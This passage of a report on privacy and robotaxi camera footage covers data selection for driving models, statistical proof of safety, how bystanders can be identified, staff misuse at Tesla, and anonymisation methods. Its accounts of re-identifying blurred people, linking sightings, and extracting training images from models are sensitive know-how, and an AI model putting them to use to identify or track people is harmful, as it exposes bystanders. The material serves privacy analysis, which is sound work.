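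Experiments with public datasets also indicate that much driving footage is redundant. *ActiveAD* (2024) reports that its method for choosing which clips to label matched or beat training on a whole dataset with 30% of the data, and that adding more brought no further gain. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) came close to the performance of training on all of nuScenes, a widely used collection of 1,000 scenes lasting 20 seconds each, with 30% of the data. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) removed up to 40% of nuPlan, which has about 1,200 hours of human driving, without making the trained model worse. Its method keeps the mix of paths that cars took and drops the repeats.

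In the most detailed of these experiments, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, combined selection with scaling laws. They divided 31,539 ten-second clips by city and ran small trials to estimate how much a model would gain from n extra clips of each:

gain = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here a is the most that a city's clips can add to the driving score, and τ sets how quickly the gain from each additional clip shrinks. If a is 10 points and τ is 500 clips, the first 500 clips add 6.3 points and the next 500 add only 2.3. The program always takes its next clip from the city where it would add the most to the score. It chose clips from Boston and Singapore first, then from Pittsburgh as the gains from those two cities shrank, and from Las Vegas last.

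This program needed over 80% fewer clips than random selection to reach the same score. On a smaller dataset that other researchers had already selected for difficult scenes, it needed 2,400 clips to match the result of training on all 4,141, which is 42% fewer.

In the same experiment, choosing the clips the model was least certain about, a long-established method, took 2 to 15 times as many clips as random choice to reach the same score. A company that used a bad rule to choose which footage to keep, and permanently deleted the rest, would lose examples it needed.

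These savings come from datasets of between six and about 1,200 hours, and the percentages may not hold for a fleet, whose footage probably repeats ordinary scenes even more often. The studies also start from data that has already been collected and stored, so they show that a company can train on less data, not that it can record or upload less. *Are All Data Necessary?* comes closest to showing that a company could upload less, because its method needs little computing power and could run in the car before any upload.

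Evidence from larger datasets supports choosing rare scenes. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues trained on 30,000 hours of driving and gained a lot by increasing the share of unusual situations. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) says the same study showed that adding rare scenarios helps more than sampling at random.

World models can learn from ordinary footage that adds little to imitation learning. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) argues that world-model training increases the benefit of additional data. A company that trains world models therefore has more reason to collect ordinary footage than the selection studies suggest, although it can still record a varied sample instead of everything.

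### Simulated and borrowed footage

A fleet cannot wait 500 years to record a rare event. Waymo says that nobody can find every unusual case on the road, and it uses simulation to discover and test some of the rarest before its cars meet them. One of its examples is a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three motorway lanes. Engineers could vary the speed, gap or road surface. Waymo drives millions of real miles a week and reports tens of billions in simulation.

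If an event happens once per 100 million miles, Waymo would expect to see it twice in 200 million miles. Engineers could generate 500 variations of each recording, but all 1,000 examples would share whatever the two originals had in common. Simulation can therefore replace a great deal of driving, and it makes the few real recordings of a rare event more valuable. It also shifts part of the demand for footage to training the world models that generate the scenes, which learn from real video. Waymo does not publish how many recorded miles its simulated ones replace.

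Companies can also train on video that other people recorded, without running a fleet. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) collects 36,204 hours of city driving from dashcam videos on YouTube, covering 10,538 towns and cities in 238 countries and territories. It is more than four times the size of the largest dataset in the NVIDIA study. However, the videos come from a single forward-facing camera, without lidar or a log of the driver's steering, so they are better for training perception systems and world models than for imitation learning.

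Alam and colleagues left out crashes because people tend to post collisions and near misses, which would have distorted a picture of everyday traffic. The same habit makes public dashcam video useful to a company looking for rare events.

The CROWD dataset contains links to YouTube videos, the start and end of each segment, and automatically generated labels, but not the videos themselves. If someone takes a video off YouTube, later users of the dataset can no longer fetch it. This gives the person who posted it more control over future copies than a company archive would, but bystanders in the video have no such control. A fleet that trains on this footage can record less itself, but the number of people on film does not fall.

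### Proving that a car is safe

Training a self-driving car and proving that it is safe both seem to require enormous mileage, but they use the miles differently. The best-known calculation of the mileage needed for proof is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND. They started with the 2013 death rate on US roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no higher.

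Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance of getting through that mile safely is R = 1 − F. For n miles in a row it is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If a car no safer than a human driver would have only a 5% chance of completing n miles without a death, then a car that does complete them has shown with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. In general, for a confidence level C:

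C = 1 − Rⁿ

Rⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and F = 0.0000000109, this gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Human drivers would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles, and with an average of three, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet now covers it in less than a year and a half.

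The calculation assumes no deaths during the test. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires enough miles to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96 / 0.2)². At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 8.8 billion miles. Showing that driverless cars are 20% safer than people would take 11 billion miles, or about 55 years for Waymo's present fleet. Tesla's owners would drive that far in ten months, but they supervise the software, so the result would measure the software and the driver together.

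Injuries are more common than deaths, so an improvement in the injury rate takes fewer miles to detect. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 161 million miles are enough to detect a 20% improvement, and Waymo has already driven more than that.

These formulas require only the number of miles and crashes, not video. A company needs footage of a crash to find out what went wrong and who was at fault, but it can use the 275 million uneventful miles as evidence without keeping any images from them.

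Such a proof strictly covers only the software that drove the miles, so retraining weakens it. Kalra and Paddock expected that verifying each improvement statistically would take many millions of miles. Companies instead run a new version through recorded and simulated scenes before releasing it. In his 2024 remark, Musk said that this checking, known as validation, had replaced computing power as the main limit on Tesla's progress. A collection of past failures and difficult scenes therefore stays useful as long as a company keeps changing its software.

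### What each purpose requires

| Purpose | Do the cameras have to run all the time? | What has to leave the car? | How long is it useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Yes | Nothing, unless the car needs remote help | A fraction of a second |
| Finding rare events | Yes, over as many miles as possible | Short clips, including false alarms | False alarms until someone reviews them; real events for years |
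| Training on ordinary driving | No, a varied sample is enough | That sample | Until newer footage replaces it |
| Testing new software | No | Clips of failures and difficult scenes | As long as the software keeps changing |
| Measuring the crash rate | No | Mileage and crash reports | Permanently, but without video |
| Investigating a crash | Yes, because nobody knows when one will happen | The recording of the crash | Until investigations and legal claims end |

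The case for continuous capture is the strongest, because a car needs constant sensor input to drive and rare events can't be predicted. There is also a good case for uploading short, selected clips and a varied sample of ordinary scenes. The case for keeping footage long-term is clear only for clips of rare events, failures and crashes.

The case for keeping ordinary street footage is weaker because a fleet can replace it. If Waymo deleted a month of quiet driving in San Francisco, its cars could record similar scenes the following month, but it might wait years for another example of a rare collision. A company might still keep ordinary footage to search for problems nobody has thought of yet, or to compare a new model with an old one on the same data. Those uses justify keeping some of it for a limited time, but they don't explain why MOIA and Wayve can keep uneventful street scenes for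 up to 15 years, or why Waymo and Tesla set no fixed limit for them.

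## What does the footage reveal about the people in it?

A single frame of a woman on a pavement shows little more than where she was, when, and that she wore a red coat. It reveals more if someone can identify her or link the frame to others. The company can already do this for riders because it has their names, phone numbers and routes. For bystanders, someone has to make the link, and there are several ways to do so from the footage.

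### Putting a name to a bystander

Face-recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. It then searches a collection of named photographs for the closest match. The picture has to be sharp enough, which usually means a few dozen pixels across the face. For a face 16 centimetres wide and a camera with a 60-degree field of view (about 1.05 radians), a rough estimate is:

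pixels across the face ≈ (0.16 / distance in metres) × (image width in pixels / 1.05)

In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a face 10 metres from the camera is about 29 pixels wide. In an image about 5,000 pixels wide, roughly what 17 megapixels implies, it is about 76 pixels wide. Both figures assume a particular field of view, and a narrower lens would put more pixels across the face. Extra resolution helps a car read distant signs, but it also makes the people it passes easier to recognise.

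Licence plates are easier still, since they exist to be read and each one leads to a registered keeper.

Software can also follow someone whose face is hidden. *Person re-identification* matches people between cameras by their build, clothes and belongings, so it can link sightings on one day but may fail when someone changes their coat. The way a person walks changes less than what they wear. Kang (2018), in the Associated Press report *Chinese 'gait recognition' tech IDs people by how they walk*, described a company whose software could identify people by their walk from up to 50 metres away, even with their faces covered.

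Sometimes the places a person goes are enough to identify them. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge (2009) used American census data to test how many workers share the same home and workplace areas. When both locations were known to the nearest census block, the typical worker shared the combination with nobody else. If footage shows someone leaving home and arriving at work, an address list may be enough to find their name.

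### How sightings add up

A fleet of self-driving cars may film the same pedestrian every day, even if each car films her for only a few seconds. In November 2025 a Palo Alto resident said that Waymo cars were passing his house every two or three minutes and made up 80% or 90% of the traffic, according to Mountain View Voice's *Nobody asked for this Waymo cars flock to quiet Palo Alto street* (2025). A resident of a dead-end street in Atlanta told WSB-TV that about 50 Waymo cars had come through between six and seven one morning.

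If cars pass at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that at least one passes during a walk of t hours is:

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

At one car every two and a half minutes, r is 24. Someone on a five-minute walk then has an 86% chance of meeting at least one car, and can expect to meet about 80 over two such walks on each of 20 working days. Those streets were unusually busy. At one car an hour, the chance of an encounter on each walk is only 8%, but over the same 40 walks the expected number is 3.3 and the chance of at least one is 96%.

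A few sightings are enough to single a person out. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location to the nearest phone mast and hour. Four of these points were enough to distinguish 95% of the people from everyone else. Street clips lack the fixed identifier that phone records have for each user, so someone has to match the clips by face, clothing, plate or address before they form a record of one person's movements. The cars must also have saved the clips, and they discard most of what their cameras capture within moments.

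### What places give away

A record of someone's movements can be used to guess things that cameras don't capture directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten people who use a street attend the church on it. Attenders walk past on three Sunday mornings out of four, and everyone else on one in twenty. Seeing someone there on one Sunday morning raises the probability that they attend from 10% to about 62%, and a second sighting raises it to 96%. Regular visits to a dialysis clinic or late arrivals at someone else's flat allow similar guesses about health and relationships. These guesses can be wrong, since a person seen outside the clinic every week may work there.

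Photographs can reveal more about people when they are matched with other records, as New York taxi data has already shown. In 2014 the city released details of 173 million taxi trips, with the cabs' licence numbers disguised so weakly that a programmer soon recovered them. Tockar (2014), in *Riding with the Stars*, matched the trips to press photographs of celebrities getting into cabs with legible numbers. This showed where the passengers had gone and what they had paid, which neither the photographs nor the trip records revealed alone. He also used the trip records to follow late-night journeys from a strip club to the addresses where they ended.

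According to its privacy policy, Waymo works out riders' frequently visited destinations and uses inferences to suggest places to go and to personalise its service, including advertising. It also collects a phone's location whenever the app is in use with location services on, even between trips. The policy doesn't mention inferring religion or illness from destinations, but a list of frequent destinations would give someone most of what they need to do so.

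### Why being visible differs from being recorded

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who works on technology and privacy, developed a theory called *contextual integrity* that explains how footage of the woman in the red coat could threaten her privacy, even though any passer-by could see her on the street. In *Privacy in Context* (2009), she argues that information is not simply public or private, because each social setting has its own norms about how information should travel. A practice threatens privacy when it breaks those norms. The theory describes any flow of information by five things: whom it concerns, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms.

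| | A passer-by notices a woman outside a clinic | A robotaxi records her there |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it concerns | The woman | The woman |
| Kind of information | A glimpse that fades from memory | An image with an exact time and place |
| Sender | The passer-by | The car |
| Recipient | Anyone the passer-by tells | The company, and anyone who later obtains the footage |
| Terms | Ordinary discretion; she can see him looking | A privacy policy she has probably never read |

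A woman on a public street is equally visible whether or not passing cars record her. A stranger who wanted to know where she had been last month would once have had to follow her, but with stored, searchable footage he could find out in minutes, and she would have no way to notice.

Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new kind of recording that breaks an old norm can still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did. People use streets to get somewhere safely, so filming a pedestrian to avoid hitting her is easy to justify. Keeping the clip for years, or allowing staff to search it by face, needs a separate justification.

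A critic can object that norms change. City dwellers already expect security cameras, dashcams and video doorbells, and in ten years they may expect robotaxis to film them too. This is a problem for a theory that starts from existing norms, though Nissenbaum also asks whether a practice is fair and respects people's freedom, and habit alone cannot settle those questions. In *Self-Driving Car Video Footage*, a short comment on recordings by Waymo and Tesla cars, Schneier (2025) expects a long argument over the rules for using and reusing such video.

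### Parked cars in Nashville

In August 2026 the Nashville Banner, a local news organisation, published a week-long inquiry into Waymo's parked cars. *Les Waymo en stationnement filment le quartier*, a French account of the inquiry, reports that the Banner found the cars filming the city's streets, including a Jaguar parked outside a church that was recording every vehicle and person that passed. De Boer's *Across Nashville, Parked Waymos Are Recording Your Neighborhood* reports that the local fleet had 50 cars and that their microphones also stayed on while they were parked. Waymo says that safeguards limit how much speech the outside microphones pick up.

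A car driving at 50 km/h has a pedestrian within 50 metres for about seven seconds. A parked car is more like a fixed security camera, because it films the same doors for hours and records who leaves and when. Jones (2025) reports in *Waymo cars spotted sitting for days on residential streets in north Houston* that, according to a resident, a Waymo stood on Moody Street in Houston for five days in December 2025. Waymo said its cars use public parking spaces between trips to avoid adding to traffic, according to SlashGear's *Idling Waymo Robotaxis Catch The Attention Of Houston Police*.

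A parked robotaxi needs its cameras to check for cyclists before it pulls out, and it may need them to detect a break-in. Both uses require a live view, and a recording would matter only if something happened. The reports from Nashville show that the cameras keep running, but not how much of the footage Waymo stores.

According to *Trust Me, Bro*, a newsletter from The Pamphleteer that is highly critical of Waymo, the company responded that it does not use facial recognition or other biometric technology to identify people, and that it collects the data mainly to drive safely, map the surroundings and improve its system. Nothing in the Nashville accounts contradicts this. If it is true, no Waymo employee is compiling a list of churchgoers, which removes the most direct harm.

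But the assurance covers only what Waymo does with the footage, not what a hacker or the police might do with a copy. Police have begun to treat the cars as a source of surveillance footage, according to 404 Media's *Waymo pauses service in downtown LA neighborhood* (2025). A company can also tell whose front door a car is facing without using biometrics. MOIA and Wayve offer firmer protection for their survey cars, because they cannot search their database for a particular person. Anyone who obtained the files could still run recognition software on them, though blurring faces and plates before storage would make that harder.

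### What staff see

Passengers may not realise that anyone can watch them inside the car. According to Michigan Public (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier compares the cabin camera to a taxi driver's rear-view mirror and thinks some supervision is reasonable, for example to find out who slashed the cushions. But a driver's presence reminds passengers that someone can see them. Raicu, who has ridden in Waymo's cars, told Neuman that being in a car without another person "makes you think it's private". Acquisti doubted that passengers get a clear reminder of the monitoring or a full account of how the company will use the data.

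The best-documented case of staff misusing car footage involves Tesla customers' cars. For *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars*, Reuters (2023) interviewed nine former employees, who said groups of staff shared customers' recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One described a video of a naked man approaching a car. Another said that a video of a 2021 crash, in which a Tesla driving fast through a residential area hit a child on a bicycle, spread through an office in San Mateo. Others shared pictures of dogs and odd road signs with jokes added.

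Tesla told customers in its privacy notice at the time that camera recordings stayed anonymous and were not linked to them or their vehicle. Seven of the former employees said the program they used could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where an owner lived. One said staff could see into people's garages. Some clips seemed to come from cars that were parked and switched off. Tesla had once received such recordings with owners' consent, but had stopped by the time of the report.

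The reporters contacted more than 300 former employees, but only a small fraction agreed to talk. The reporters could not obtain any of the images, or establish how common the sharing was and whether it continued. Some former staff said they had seen colleagues share clips only for work, such as asking for help with a label. Tesla did not answer the reporters' detailed questions. Still, the accounts agree on a weakness shared by any company with human labellers, which is that people need access to footage to label it and can usually use that access to watch clips for fun.

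Henry Yeh, a Tesla owner in San Francisco, filed a proposed class action against the company on behalf of other owners the day after the report appeared. Tesla's purchase contracts, which the child on the bicycle had not signed, send most disputes to private arbitration unless the buyer opts out. Yeh's case appears to have gone to arbitration, without a public ruling on whether the sharing was illegal.

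### Children as passengers

In September 2026 Waymo began offering rides to 13- to 17-year-olds in Nashville, the second city after Phoenix to have them, according to Williams in *Local Waymo service now available to teens ages 13-17*. A parent has to give permission, according to Hauser (2026) in *Parents weigh in on new Waymo teen account*, but the teenager is the one on camera.

Waymo's policy allows it to show the parent's account a teenager's live location and route, past trips, any incidents during them, and other information related to safety, which is a broad category. Many parents will want this, and a 13-year-old alone in a driverless car is safer if an adult can find her. But the trip history also records visits to a friend's house, a counsellor or a clinic, which a 16-year-old who took the bus could keep to herself. In Nissenbaum's framework, the parent becomes a new recipient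 of this information, under conditions the teenager did not set.

Waymo also says that it does not knowingly sell or share the personal information of anyone under 16 for advertising. Teen accounts run to age 17, so this promise does not cover riders aged 16 and 17. The policy lists identifiers and online activity, but not cabin video, as the data about these riders that may go to advertising partners.

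The two 15-year-olds whom Waymo reported to the police in San Mateo could not have had teen accounts there. Police said that Waymo's systems had detected behaviour that triggered a safety response. The police then joked about the arrest in a post quoted by Neuman: "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" The car recorded the teenagers whether or not Waymo knew their ages. Younger children who ride with their parents have no accounts, but the cabin camera films them too.

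### Can a trained model reproduce the people it learned from?

Deleting a recording may not delete everything a company has learned from it. A neural network usually keeps general patterns, but it can also memorise a training example closely enough to reproduce it.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues tested whether image generators reproduce their training images. They took the 350,000 most frequently repeated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and entered each one's caption 500 times. If many of the results for a caption were nearly identical, the model had probably memorised the image. They found 109 near-copies of training images, including photographs of real people. That is about 0.03% of the images they tried, which they chose because repeated images are the most likely to be memorised.

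Repetition was the main cause, but not the only one. The team also tried 500 highly unusual images on Imagen, a Google model, and recovered three that appeared only once in the training data. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen and colleagues (2024) also extracted training videos from every openly available video model they tested, and found that models can memorise movement as well as appearance.

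A world model's weights are too small to store most of its training footage. GAIA-3 has 15 billion weights, which take up about 30 gigabytes at two bytes each. One camera's compressed video at 8 Mbps fills 3.6 gigabytes an hour, so the 8,192 hours in NVIDIA's scaling study would fill about 29,000 gigabytes. Weights of that size could hold at most 0.1% of it. A world model is therefore unlikely to reproduce an ordinary pedestrian from an ordinary clip.

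People in rare clips face a greater risk that their images can be recovered from a trained model. Companies deliberately raise the share of unusual scenes in training, so a clip of a collision is both an outlier and likely to be repeated, the two conditions under which Carlini and colleagues recovered training images. The person whose image is most likely to be recoverable may be someone a car hit or nearly hit. An outsider would still need access to the model, and Waymo, Tesla and Wayve keep theirs private, which also prevents independent researchers from testing them. If the model works by continuing a given clip, an attacker might also need the opening frames, which may already show the person.

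Extracting training images from a network that outputs only steering and acceleration is much harder, since the network never produces an image, but it is possible in principle. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim and colleagues (2022) recovered training images from the weights of small classifiers trained on a few hundred pictures. Nobody has shown that this works on anything near the size of a driving network, though the weights of those networks are stored in cars that customers own.

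If a model has memorised footage of someone, deleting the original clip doesn't remove the copy in the model's weights. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without that clip, which is expensive for one person's request.

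## Can a car learn to drive from footage that does not identify people?

Retraining a model without one person's clip is expensive, so it makes more sense to remove identifying details before training starts. Engineers can alter the images, convert them into text or numbers, leave the recordings in the car, or delete them quickly. Each method limits what the car can learn or what engineers can check, and none removes all risk that someone will recognise a person in the footage.

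### Blurring faces and licence plates

Blurring software uses a neural network, called a detector, to find faces and license plates, then blurs or covers those parts of the image. A car trained on the altered footage might be worse at noticing people on the road, whose faces are not obscured.

In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) tested this on Cityscapes and BDD100K, two public collections of street images recorded from cars. They altered the people in the training images, trained a network to find and outline objects, and tested it on unaltered images. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the network finds more objects and outlines them more accurately.

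| Change to the training images | All objects, Cityscapes | People, Cityscapes | People, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Blurred faces | 36.4 | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| Computer-generated faces | 36.6 | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Blurred bodies | 31.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Computer-generated bodies | 34.6 | 20.3 | 12.8 |

Blurring faces in street images made almost no difference, because these images contain few clear faces. Hukkelås and Lindseth's face detector found a face on only 25% of the people in the Cityscapes training images and 7% of those in BDD100K. On a collection of everyday photographs, where faces are larger, blurring them cut the score for locating people's joints from 65.2 to 53.5. The researchers suspect the network had learned to treat the blur as a sign of a person.

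Newer datasets support the result for street images. For *R-LiViT*, Mirlach, Wan and colleagues (2025) filmed three German road junctions from a 4.5-metre mast and blurred 5,122 faces, plates and other identifying marks by hand. They found no effect on common detectors, though most people were far from the camera. For *MicroVision*, Rasch and Pai (2026) filmed from much closer, with a camera on the handlebars of a bicycle or e-scooter, or held by someone walking through Gothenburg. The largest drop among their three detectors was from 0.731 to 0.726 on a scale from 0 to 1.

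These experiments tested whether a network can find people. None of them trained a network to predict what a pedestrian will do, or to drive.

### The faces that software misses

Blurring protects people only if the software finds them. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) compared several free tools with their own on 300 hand-labelled street images. They counted a face or plate as protected if the tool blurred at least 80% of the area around it.

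| Tool, at its default settings | Faces protected | Plates protected |
|---|---|---|
| EgoBlur | 42.7% | 40.7% |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 73.0% |
| deface | 96.6% | Does not cover plates |
| Buettner and colleagues' tool | 97.1% | 93.4% |

EgoBlur's developers designed it for video from wearable cameras, which may explain its poor result. Even a good tool has many chances to fail on video. If it missed 3% of faces at random, the chance that it would leave a face uncovered in at least one of 30 frames would be:

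1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

The software tends to miss the same difficult faces repeatedly, such as tiny ones or those behind a windscreen, rather than random ones. Fewer people are therefore exposed than the formula implies, but they are exposed in more frames. Software that follows each person through a clip could catch many of the missed faces, and Buettner and colleagues plan to add this.

The strength of the blur also matters. In one test, an attacker had the original images and used recognition software to match each altered face to the right one out of 225. The software succeeded 49.8% of the time with a light blur and 4.0% with the strong blur that Buettner and colleagues use. They cover plates with solid white because software might reconstruct blurred characters by combining several frames.

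Their tool takes about three seconds per image on one powerful graphics card. A 30-second clip from 29 cameras, at ten images a second, contains 8,700 images and would take more than seven hours. A company could process a few important clips this way, but would need a faster detector for a whole fleet's uploads.

### Replacing faces and bodies

Blurring a head also hides which way it is facing. Buettner and colleagues' tool can instead generate a new face. It estimates the head's position in three dimensions, and an image generator paints a different face at the same angle. The generator starts from the blurred head and never receives the original. The researchers used an existing network to locate people's joints in the original and altered images, and scored how closely the two sets of results agreed. On their own recordings, the score was 54.1 out of 100 with blurring and 79.6 with generated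 faces. For points on the head alone, the scores were 22.1 and 69.7.

The attacker's success rate also rose slightly, from 4.0% to 6.2%, or from 9 to 14 of the 225 faces. Realistic faces do not guarantee privacy. When Buettner and colleagues reproduced an older generator called LDFA, the attacker matched 64.9% of the faces, partly because LDFA's detector had missed 38 of them. Even among the faces LDFA had replaced, the attacker matched 57.8%.

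Replacing the whole body also removes clothing, but it damages the training data more. In Hukkelås and Lindseth's experiment, generated bodies cut the Cityscapes score for people from 35.0 to 20.3. The generator made errors in body shape and lighting, and a network trained on unnatural-looking people is worse at detecting real people.

Image generators have improved since 2023. In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to describe each person's build, pose and actions, chose new clothing colours at random, and had a generator draw a replacement. On photographs from a university campus, recognition software ranked the right person first in 62.4% of searches before the replacement and 16.9% after.

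They then ran an existing network on original and altered Cityscapes images and compared the outlines it produced, scoring a perfect match as 1. Roads scored 0.996 and people 0.778. These figures show how a network trained on ordinary images handles altered ones, so they can't be compared directly with the 2023 training results. The full system took 133.5 seconds per image on two graphics cards, so the 8,700-image clip would take about 13 days.

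### Why a blurred person is still recognisable

Someone who knows a person can often recognise them without seeing their face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people an hour walk past a clinic, one in 20 wears a red coat and one in ten carries a black rucksack. If the coat and the rucksack are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is:

200 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1 person an hour

A colleague who knows the woman's coat and rucksack, and roughly when she left work, could pick her out of the blurred footage. If the camera filmed her coming out of her front door, the colleague could identify her without recognising the coat.

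Aufschläger, Shoeb and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Clues*, measured how often a person can be identified from a written description. An AI model turned each photograph of a person into a list of features such as "black backpack" and "short black hair", and a second model searched for the same person using only these lists. In a set of 750 people, the second model ranked the right person first 31.8% of the time, compared with 94.3% for software that used the images. On a harder set, it did so 11.5% of the time.

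Recognition software also works poorly with unfamiliar cameras. The image software's success rate fell to 9.9% when it was trained on one set of cameras and tested on another. This makes it harder to follow strangers across a city, but it offers little protection against someone who already knows the place and time and has only a few people to choose from.

Deleting the location from a file may not hide where it was recorded. Aufschläger and colleagues' 2026 paper cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model, using web search and zoom, located photographs of people at private homes with a typical error of 1.09 kilometres. In 1,525 street images from the Cityscapes dataset, their own system found 1,107 further details that could help to identify someone, mostly vehicle markings and written signs.

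*SVIA* (2025) goes furthest, altering buildings and roads as well as people and vehicles so that viewers cannot tell where an image was taken. It reports that the images remain useful for training. However, when Aufschläger and colleagues compared it with their own method, the overlap score was only 0.150 for people and 0.677 for buildings. A car may no longer learn much about streets from images altered this heavily.

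### Turning video into text

Rezaei, Sookhak and Patooghy (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Through Vision to Text Transformation*, propose sending text descriptions of images instead of the images themselves. They designed the system for roadside cameras that catch traffic offences. An AI model describes the image, a second program chooses more specific prompts, such as ones about vehicles or pedestrians, and a third checks those choices against a library of text. This cycle runs three times.

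The resulting text had about 77% more distinct words and 50% more detail than text from the existing approaches it was compared with. To test privacy, the researchers rebuilt the pictures and compared them with the originals. On two collections of face photographs, the similarity scores were 0.85 and 0.83, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.89 and 0.87 for an earlier method of protecting faces. The improvement is small, and the scores are surprisingly high for a method meant to keep visual details out of its output.

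More detailed descriptions also reduce privacy, since a list of clothes and belongings is enough to find some people. Rezaei and colleagues did not train a driving model on the text, so their results don't show whether a car could learn from it. A sentence such as "a woman is waiting at the kerb" leaves out that she is 1.2 metres from the lane and moving towards it at 0.4 metres per second. If engineers added those numbers for everyone in the scene, they would have a list of objects, which a car can produce without writing sentences.

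### Keeping only measurements

A car could delete its video and upload only a list of the objects its perception software detected around it, with their positions, sizes and speeds. Waymo's scaling study shows that a model can learn a great deal from such data.

One weakness is that the list reproduces any mistakes the perception software makes. If the software fails to detect a pushchair, the list omits it, and nobody can correct the error without the images. Networks that recognise objects therefore still need pictures to learn from, and end-to-end models need video.

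Another option is to upload *features*, the numbers that a neural network calculates partway through analysing an image. They look meaningless to a person, but software can sometimes turn them back into a picture. *License Plate Privacy in Collaborative Visual Analysis of Traffic Scenes* (2022) rebuilt street images from features and used plate-reading software to measure how much private information remained. Leaving out some of the features removed fine detail from the rebuilt images, much as blurring does. Features are also specific to the network that produced them, so a company that retrains its network may not be able to reuse the features it has already collected.

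### Gaze, posture and age

The best argument against anonymising training footage is that a person's appearance helps predict what they will do. A pedestrian who has seen the car may wait, one looking at a phone may step out, and a small child may run after a ball.

Several experiments measure parts of this effect. *VRU-CIPI* (2025) predicted whether people at junctions would cross. Its model was right 93.28% of the time when it used location, movement and the layout of the junction. Adding body pose, including the direction the person was facing and looking, raised this to 96.45%, removing nearly half of the errors. In *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network* (2025), accuracy fell by 7% to 8% when the model received only movement data, without images.

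The direction of the head and eyes matters less on its own. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) reports that removing attention and gaze data lowered the model's score from 0.90 to 0.88. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026), a virtual-reality study, found that head direction reduced the error in a pedestrian's predicted final position by about 3%, to 23 centimetres. Eye direction improved the prediction further, possibly because people move their eyes before they turn their heads.

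These results are a good reason to preserve posture, but a much weaker reason to preserve identity. Blurring a face leaves the legs, shoulders and walking speed visible. Height and body proportions provide most of the information a car needs about a child's age. Replacing a face with a generated one can preserve head direction, with a typical error of 3.3 degrees in Buettner and colleagues' own recordings, compared with 5.4 degrees for blurring.

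Eyes are often too small to use anyway. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a face 10 metres away is about 29 pixels across, by the estimate used earlier for face recognition. An eye is about a fifth as wide as a face, so it is five or six pixels wide at that distance and two at 30 metres. A sharper camera would capture eyes from further away, but it would also make faces easier to recognise.

Posture can also identify people, since even a moving stick figure records how someone walks. Keeping posture data is less risky than keeping the video, but a company could not call the data anonymous without testing it.

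### Leaving the recordings in the car

Most footage already stays in customers' cars because upload triggers select only certain clips to send to the company. This reduces the number of people in the company's archive and does little harm to driving performance if the triggers are good, but the uploaded clips still show identifiable people, often during a crash or a near miss.

*Federated learning* would let cars contribute to training without uploading clips. Each car downloads the current network, trains it on its own recordings while parked, and sends back only the changes to the weights. The company combines the changes and gives more influence to cars that trained on more clips:

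new weight = old weight + Σ (nₖ / n) × Δₖ

Here nₖ is the number of clips that car k used, n is the total for all cars, and Δₖ is the change that car k calculated. Suppose one car trained on 30 clips and calculated that a weight should rise by 0.04, while another trained on 10 and calculated that it should fall by 0.04. The combined change is 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.04 = +0.02. The company sends out the new weights and repeats the process, usually many times.

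The method suits imitation learning because the driver's steering and speed already provide the right answers. It suits perception training less well because human labellers cannot see the recordings and the most accurate labelling software is too large to run in a car. Engineers also cannot examine a failure or replay it with new software.

The updates can be larger than the clips they replace. The biggest model in Waymo's scaling study had 118 million weights. At two bytes each, one update would be 236 megabytes, about the size of 47 five-megabyte clips. Every participating car would have to send one in each round.

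Some identification risk remains, because an update depends on the clips that produced it. Researchers have reconstructed training images from the updates of small networks trained on only a few pictures. Software can combine the updates so that the company sees only the total, or add random noise to hide each car's contribution, but the noise makes the network less accurate. The recordings also remain on the car's storage, where a thief or an investigator might find them. The privacy gain is smaller with robotaxis, because the company owns the cars and can copy their storage at any time.

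### Deleting footage sooner

A retention limit doesn't alter the images, so it costs nothing in image quality. It limits how much a company has at any moment:

footage stored = footage saved per day × days kept

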